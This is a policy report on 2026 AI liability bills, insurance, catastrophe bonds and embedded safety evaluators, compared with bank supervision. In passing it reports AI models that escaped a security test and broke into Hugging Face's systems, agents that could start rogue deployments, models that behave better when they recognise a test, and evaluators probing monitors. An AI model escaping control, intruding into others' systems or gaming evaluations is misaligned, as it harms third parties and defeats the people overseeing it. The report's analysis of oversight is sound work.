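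Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with a law to register AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both and that the Business Software Alliance feared California would create a separate system of standards. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. Developers may still want an assessment to reassure customers, but the law no longer offers them legal protection in return, as originally proposed.

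A shield would have been a weak incentive for the companies least able to pay for a disaster. If a developer has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm and can afford to pay for it, full protection is worth $20 million to it, so it might accept $10 million of safety work to get the certificate. For a start-up with the same risk but only $100 million of assets, protection would be worth only $2 million, so it would be better off without the certificate. An indemnity fee would not have this weakness, because it depends on the possible harm rather than the company's wealth.

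### Immunity in return for disclosure

Two other bills would have protected developers for publishing information, without requiring a certificate.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It covers mistakes that an AI product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The developer would be immune from civil claims if it published a model card describing the product's training data, test results and limits, and a model specification containing the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. The developer would also have to explain known weaknesses to professional users.

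According to the Office of Sen. Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, developers currently face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. A doctor who knows that a model often misreads a certain kind of scan can check those scans more carefully. But Lummis' bill sets no standard for how well the model must perform. A developer that fully disclosed a high error rate it could have reduced cheaply would keep its immunity unless its conduct amounted to recklessness or wilful misconduct.

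The bill keeps the published information fairly current. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new weakness, whereas a bank can keep a rating for more than a year. A developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* showed the bill still in committee in mid-2026.

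Illinois considered shielding developers from liability for much larger harms. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) covered harm that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have either helped someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or done something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would not be liable if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, published a report on the model's risks, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

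The developer would write the protocol itself, and the bill set no maximum level of risk. The shield also had an odd threshold, since a developer could have been liable for seriously injuring 99 people but protected if it injured 100. Some companies could pay for harm well above the bill's threshold. Anthropic, for example, agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and is paying it from its own funds.

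OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB 3444 (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). Anthropic backed a rival bill without the same shield from lawsuits, and experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar. The bill missed its committee deadline in May 2026 and went back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois instead enacted a law that will require large developers to publish safety frameworks from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

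### Why private insurers are withdrawing

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of private certifiers. An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money, so it has a better reason than a certifier to be strict. The difficulty is finding insurers willing to offer this coverage.

Many are trying to avoid AI risk altogether. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The figure comes from CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think tank report that gives three main reasons for the withdrawal:

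- **The largest possible loss is enormous.** One fault in a popular model could harm thousands of customers at once.
- **Insurers have no typical loss to work from.** A false answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while other AI-related losses have run to millions or billions of dollars.
- **Insurers can't see what they are insuring.** They often don't know which models a company uses or whether its safeguards exist.

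An example shows why the first problem is so serious. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million, their combined losses average $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if the companies all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of 100. Deposit insurers have the same problem with banks that fail together.

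Developers can buy only limited insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, and specialist insurers offer each customer at most $25 million to $50 million. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for the largest losses. It acknowledges that this would be harder to design than the nuclear scheme, which covers about a hundred reactors at known sites. Officials would have to decide whether an AI model had caused losses spread across thousands of businesses.

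### Catastrophe bonds

Investors might take on some of the risk that insurers won't cover. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return called a coupon. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it.

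The proposal assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average and demand another four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

For $100 million of cover, a developer would pay $10 million to $14 million a year, while the average payout would be $2 million. Part of the coupon would depend on an independent safety index, so safer developers would pay less. If the safest paid 10% and the riskiest 14%, the difference would be $4 million a year, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions that leading developers already spend each year on safety and compliance, according to AI Frontiers.

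The payout conditions are also hard to set. Waiting for a court to award damages could take years. Paying when a measurable event occurs is faster, but someone has to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. A third option is to pay when the whole industry's losses pass a certain level. This avoids arguments over who was responsible, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

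AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, and that the market might later reach $3 billion to $5 billion. The initial cover would pay for at most half of the smallest property disaster defined in the Illinois bill. Investors would also want extra compensation because a major AI accident would probably lower technology share prices at the same time. The bonds can't price the risk of human extinction, because no one would survive to receive a payout.

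### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance creates moral hazard, but it can also make a developer safer if the insurer demands precautions that the developer would have skipped. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when this gain in safety is likely to outweigh the moral hazard.

He finds less potential when the victims are customers, because a company that harms its customers already risks losing business. Insurance can help more when an accident hurts outsiders, when a company has too few assets to pay damages, or when its founders are overconfident. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS notes that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it had little leverage to demand compensation.

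An insurer's incentive to require precautions depends on how much of the loss it covers. The developer at the start of this section refused to spend $100 million a year to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster. An insurer that had to pay the full loss would save an average of $500 million a year from that precaution, so it would insist on it. But an insurer that covered only the first $300 million would save just $300,000 a year and have almost no reason to require it.

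Trout therefore favours a law requiring a few leading developers to buy large amounts of catastrophe cover, while leaving routine risks to the ordinary market. Ideally, one specialised mutual, owned by the developers, would insure them all. Developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer they wholly own, because that would leave no outsider's money at risk.

A sole insurer would not need to lower its standards to win customers. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, critics whom CSIS cites, found that cyber insurers competed on price and did little to improve security. A mutual would also give developers a reason to monitor each other. FDIC rebates once gave banks a similar reason, but each bank bore only a tiny part of the cost of another's failure, while each member of a mutual with five equal members would bear a fifth. The members might still agree to be lenient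 with one another, particularly if they expected the state to cover very large losses.

Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. He says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

He is still working on state insurance. In *Cristian Trout*, a description of his current research, he sets out to design a federal backstop for disasters that cost more than about $10 billion. The government could charge for the risk or require security measures without trying to price it. He thinks the critical challenge is predicting the losses, and he warns that a badly designed backstop would subsidise AI companies. If the true chance of the $510 billion disaster were 1 in 10,000 but the experts settled on 1 in 100,000, a developer would pay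 $5 million for protection worth $50 million, a state subsidy of $45 million for every training run.

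## 2026: AI safety audits compared with bank examinations

A bank regulator can raise a bank's premium or refuse it a loan because examiners have given it a poor grade. A government that wanted to treat AI developers the same way would need somebody to grade them. In 2026 members of Congress drafted several bills on who might grade them, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought outside evaluators into their offices.

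### Audits that the law would require

The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July 2026. It covers every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and larger developers have more duties. Revenue and spending in the table are totals for the previous three years.

| | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
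|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess the company continuously |

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. Roughly, these are risks that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model might commit a serious crime without human oversight, escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon.

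The annual audit checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass easily, just as a bank's staff could follow lending rules that let them lend to anyone. The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, has to judge whether the framework and the company's controls are good enough. In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan circulated an earlier version as a House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which combined the two jobs in a single review.

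A new official at the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. Each applicant would propose its own tests and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

The FRONTIER Act also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms would take the job if one mistake could make them pay for a disaster, but the protection means that a careless verifier risks little beyond losing its licence.

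States could no longer impose their own new duties on safety disclosure, audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the laws this clause is aimed at, including SB 315, the frontier safety law Illinois enacted in 2026.

### Tests before release, and a self-regulator

Other plans would have the government examine models itself. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, a developer can voluntarily give officials a new model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their model weights, and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before release.

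The NSA could then only offer guidance. King & Spalding point out that Warner's bill would not require government approval, make the developer fix anything, or delay the release if testing took longer than 21 days. A developer that refused access could owe at least $100,000 a day. That minimum is about 2% of daily revenue for a company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's revenue test for a very large developer.

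Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with them. FINRA has power over brokers because they generally have to be members to deal with the public. An AI version would need a similar legal requirement for membership, or developers could leave if they disliked its findings.

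Nothing in the FRONTIER Act, the Secure AI Act or the executive order offers a developer public money, contracts or legal protection in return for a good result. The FRONTIER Act would spare developers some state regulation regardless of their results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work there with access like an employee's. He cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started on these terms, and again compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners. Anthropic said it can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that evidence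 and tell the public what they conclude from it.

The team has six members, who use the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. When METR staff earlier reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, the terms had let the company block publication or cut anything. Anthropic made no cuts to that review, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

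OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

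The terms differ a good deal. The terms for Apollo and Transluce come mostly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Open-ended | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models and selected tests |
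| What the company can remove from a report | Some non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on unreleased models |
| Whether the evaluator can tell the public how the cuts affected its conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would get access like an employee's. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz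 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the programme broke Altman's promise but was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily done something useful.

### Access and independence

Federal law lets bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank can't refuse. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies agreed to it.

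*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) attacks the comparison with bank supervisors and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could take away any authority it has, and that it isn't independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to turn down an audit.

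Gyges wrote before METR's team started, and the evaluators have since shown some independence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July 2026 was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also argued that those models had plausibly crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. METR published this despite its ties to Anthropic. It is harder to say whether METR could publish something that threatened a product launch, because nobody has tried.

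The FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer to give its verifier access to its systems, staff and unredacted records on request, or pay up to $1 million a day. The verifier would have to list any important limits on its access in its report. By contrast, OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond what they first agreed, and Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves.

Banks pay for their own supervision through fees and premiums, but a bank that dislikes its examiner can't take its fee elsewhere. The bill has the developer choose and pay its verifier. For the annual audit, it bars the developer and auditor from owning a stake in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. These rules stop a developer from buying a good report outright, but they do less about a verifier's fear of losing a client. A verifier with two equally large clients would lose half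 its income if one left, and there may be only a handful of clients to compete for.

Nonprofits avoid some of this by raising money elsewhere. By August 2026, METR had commitments of about $71 million from six months of fundraising, although it also lists free access and computing credits from the companies among its support. Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI. By contrast, Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

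Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The announcement acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. A government levy on all developers, used to pay evaluators the government assigns, would be closer to how bank supervision works.

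### Who sees the findings

Bank examiners keep a bank's rating secret from the public, but the FDIC sees it in full and can charge the bank a higher premium for a poor one. An evaluator at an AI company has no such powers and relies mostly on publicity to influence the company, so redacting the evaluator's findings weakens oversight more than keeping a bank's rating secret does.

When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let it publish its main conclusions about risk freely but cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, and withholding the information may even be good for safety. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not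 discuss, but readers still have to take its word for what the evidence showed, and METR thought that much of it could be read in more than one way.

Information from employees is especially hard to use. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to tell the company before any serious discussion, NPR reports. This would probably make employees hesitate to report a manager.

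A government that based its support on public reports like these would rely on evidence that the developer had edited. The FRONTIER Act addresses this problem fairly well. The verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not press for changes to a draft that officials had never seen. Only the public version would have redactions, each with a stated reason, and officials could challenge any that went too far.

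### A common scale

Bank examiners at different agencies use the same rating scale, yet the choice of examiner alone changes about 9% of ratings. AI verifiers would start without a shared manual. They would have to meet some minimum requirements, but each would use the tests and methods in its own licence application. The FRONTIER Act does not require them to give a grade.

Verifiers would decide whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Nobody has a good way to tell which estimate of that likelihood is right. Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $100 billion and might cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 gets an average loss of $50 billion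 and approves the model, while one who puts it at 1 in 40 gets $125 billion and rejects it.

This standard also suits a regulator better than an insurer. Suppose another model could cause the same disaster with a probability of 1 in 200, but has benefits of only $20 billion. Its average loss is $25 billion, so it fails, although it is half as dangerous as the model that passed. A government that had promised to pay for disasters would want to charge the developer of the more dangerous model more, however useful the model was, just as examiners don't give a bank a better rating because its loans do a lot of good.

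One evaluator looking at several companies could at least compare them. METR did something like this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without the company's permission or control, but could not make them very hard to shut down. METR expected the risk to grow within months.

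### No record of failures

The FDIC built its 2016 formula from hundreds of bank failures. If ten companies trained frontier AI models and each had a 5% chance a year of a serious accident, regulators would see one accident every two years on average. They would need a century to collect 50, which is about the minimum number of cases that statistical models of bank failure have needed. By then, AI models would bear no resemblance to the ones in the early data.

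Officials could study near misses instead. In 2006, when few banks had failed recently, the FDIC's formula predicted poor ratings rather than failures. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report thefts of model weights, losses of control, and cases where a model deceived its developer to get around safety controls. After a few years, officials could check whether developers with good audits had fewer such incidents.

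This has two problems. A developer that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, so careful companies may have the worst figures. Small incidents may also have different causes from large ones. A bank that makes many small bad loans probably has poor lending standards, which could also cause it to fail, but nobody yet knows whether a developer whose models often misbehave in minor ways is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

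### How quickly a result goes out of date

A bank can go 18 months between examinations, though its rating becomes noticeably less informative after about six months. AI models change faster, so the FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to report at least every six months. If the verifier decided between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the government. Officials could also order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change to a model.

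Careful reviews take time, though. On 5 November, METR published its view of Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. A government that waited for such a review before releasing a loan payment would be judging the company partly on models it had already replaced.

### The nearest thing to a stress test

A bank stress test puts every bank through the same imaginary recession. The closest equivalent for AI may be the work of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that gives different models the same hard task and measures how far they get.

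A test of whether a model can break into a simulated computer network gives a result that is easier to compare than a written review, because the model either gets in or doesn't. But a bank stress test estimates a bank's losses and also checks whether it has enough capital to absorb them. A capability test on its own measures how much harm a model could do and doesn't measure the protection around it.

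Suppose one developer's model would succeed in every attack it attempts without monitoring, and the developer's monitors stop 99 attacks in 100. Another developer's weaker model would succeed half the time, but its monitors stop only 90 attacks in 100. The first developer lets through 1 successful attack per 100 attempts and the second lets through 5. A rule based only on the capability test would exclude the first developer, even though it is safer.

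Capability tests would be better used to decide how much protection a developer needs, as the Federal Reserve uses stress tests to set how much capital a bank must hold. Someone would then have to test that protection, as METR has begun to do by trying to get past the monitoring systems at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Testing a finished model also misses what happens earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose well before release. It gives other reasons why such tests are not enough. Companies use new models internally for long periods before anyone outside sees them. Much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings. A model may also recognise a test and behave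 better than usual, a little like a bank that raises its capital ratio just before a stress test.

### What happens to a developer that loses support

Regulators can refuse to lend to a hopeless bank partly because the FDIC knows how to close it and pay its customers quickly.

AI developers have no equivalent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only if the Secretary newly found that the danger remained. The order could be narrow, such as one that stopped one group of customers from using a model or banned a single use inside the company. But nobody would have the job of moving customers to another developer or keeping the model's weights safe if the company collapsed.

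Officials would find it easier to refuse ordinary support to an AI developer than to a bank, but the refusal would also do less to change the developer's behaviour. A bank that loses access to emergency loans may fail within a week, while a developer that loses a tax break or a public contract will usually carry on with private money. Suspending a developer's service would be harder, because thousands of businesses that depend on it could lose it overnight. If only three or four companies could supply such a service, officials would hesitate for much the same reasons that they hesitate to close a very large bank.

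### A failed audit, step by step

Suppose a developer has earned $12 billion over three years, about $11 million a day, and spent $30 billion on AI. It uses thousands of AI agents to write its software and monitors 80% of them. On 1 March its verifier reports that 80% is not enough and recommends monitoring all of them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the next month would go like this:

1. The Commerce Department receives the report on 1 March, the same day as the developer.
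2. By 15 March the developer has to tell the verifier what it will do about the recommendation.
3. By 22 March the verifier has to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. By 31 March the developer has to send the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

If the developer meets every deadline but announces that it will change nothing, the consequences depend on what it had promised. If it had stated in its published framework that it monitored every agent, it has broken its own rules and could owe up to $1 million a day, or 9% of its revenue, which is probably more than monitoring the remaining agents would cost.

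If the developer had promised only 80% in its framework, it might owe nothing. The fines for very large developers cover refused access, missed deadlines and false statements, and the bill leaves it to later regulations to specify when a developer must carry out a verifier's advice. A developer would therefore have a reason to promise as little as possible, though regulators could remove that reason by writing strict minimum requirements for frameworks.

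If the verifier instead decided that the unmonitored agents posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend those agents and leave the rest of the business alone. Ignoring such an order could cost the company up to $10 million a day, nearly all of its revenue, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

The other arrangements would do much less:

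| Arrangement | What would probably happen |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Officials might never find the gap, because they test models before release and not the way a company uses them internally |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | The same, and the developer could ignore any guidance it received |
| A self-regulator like FINRA | It could fine or expel the developer, if the law made membership compulsory |
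| An evaluator on METR's terms at Anthropic | It would publish its criticism, perhaps without the key evidence, and the developer could end the arrangement |
| An evaluator on Transluce's terms at OpenAI | If the agents ran on an unreleased model, the public would hear nothing, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would get the full findings |

Examiners might downgrade a bank with a comparable weakness from a 2 rating to a 4, and the usual penalties would follow without a court case or a new law.

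A government could attach similar consequences to the opinion of 22 March, for example by withholding permits and contracts, or raising an indemnity fee, until the verifier was satisfied. This would put the verifier under far more pressure. A month's delay in powering a very large data centre can waste around $2 billion, while the verifier might earn $20 million a year from the developer. The bill would not stop the developer from hiring a different verifier for the next report.
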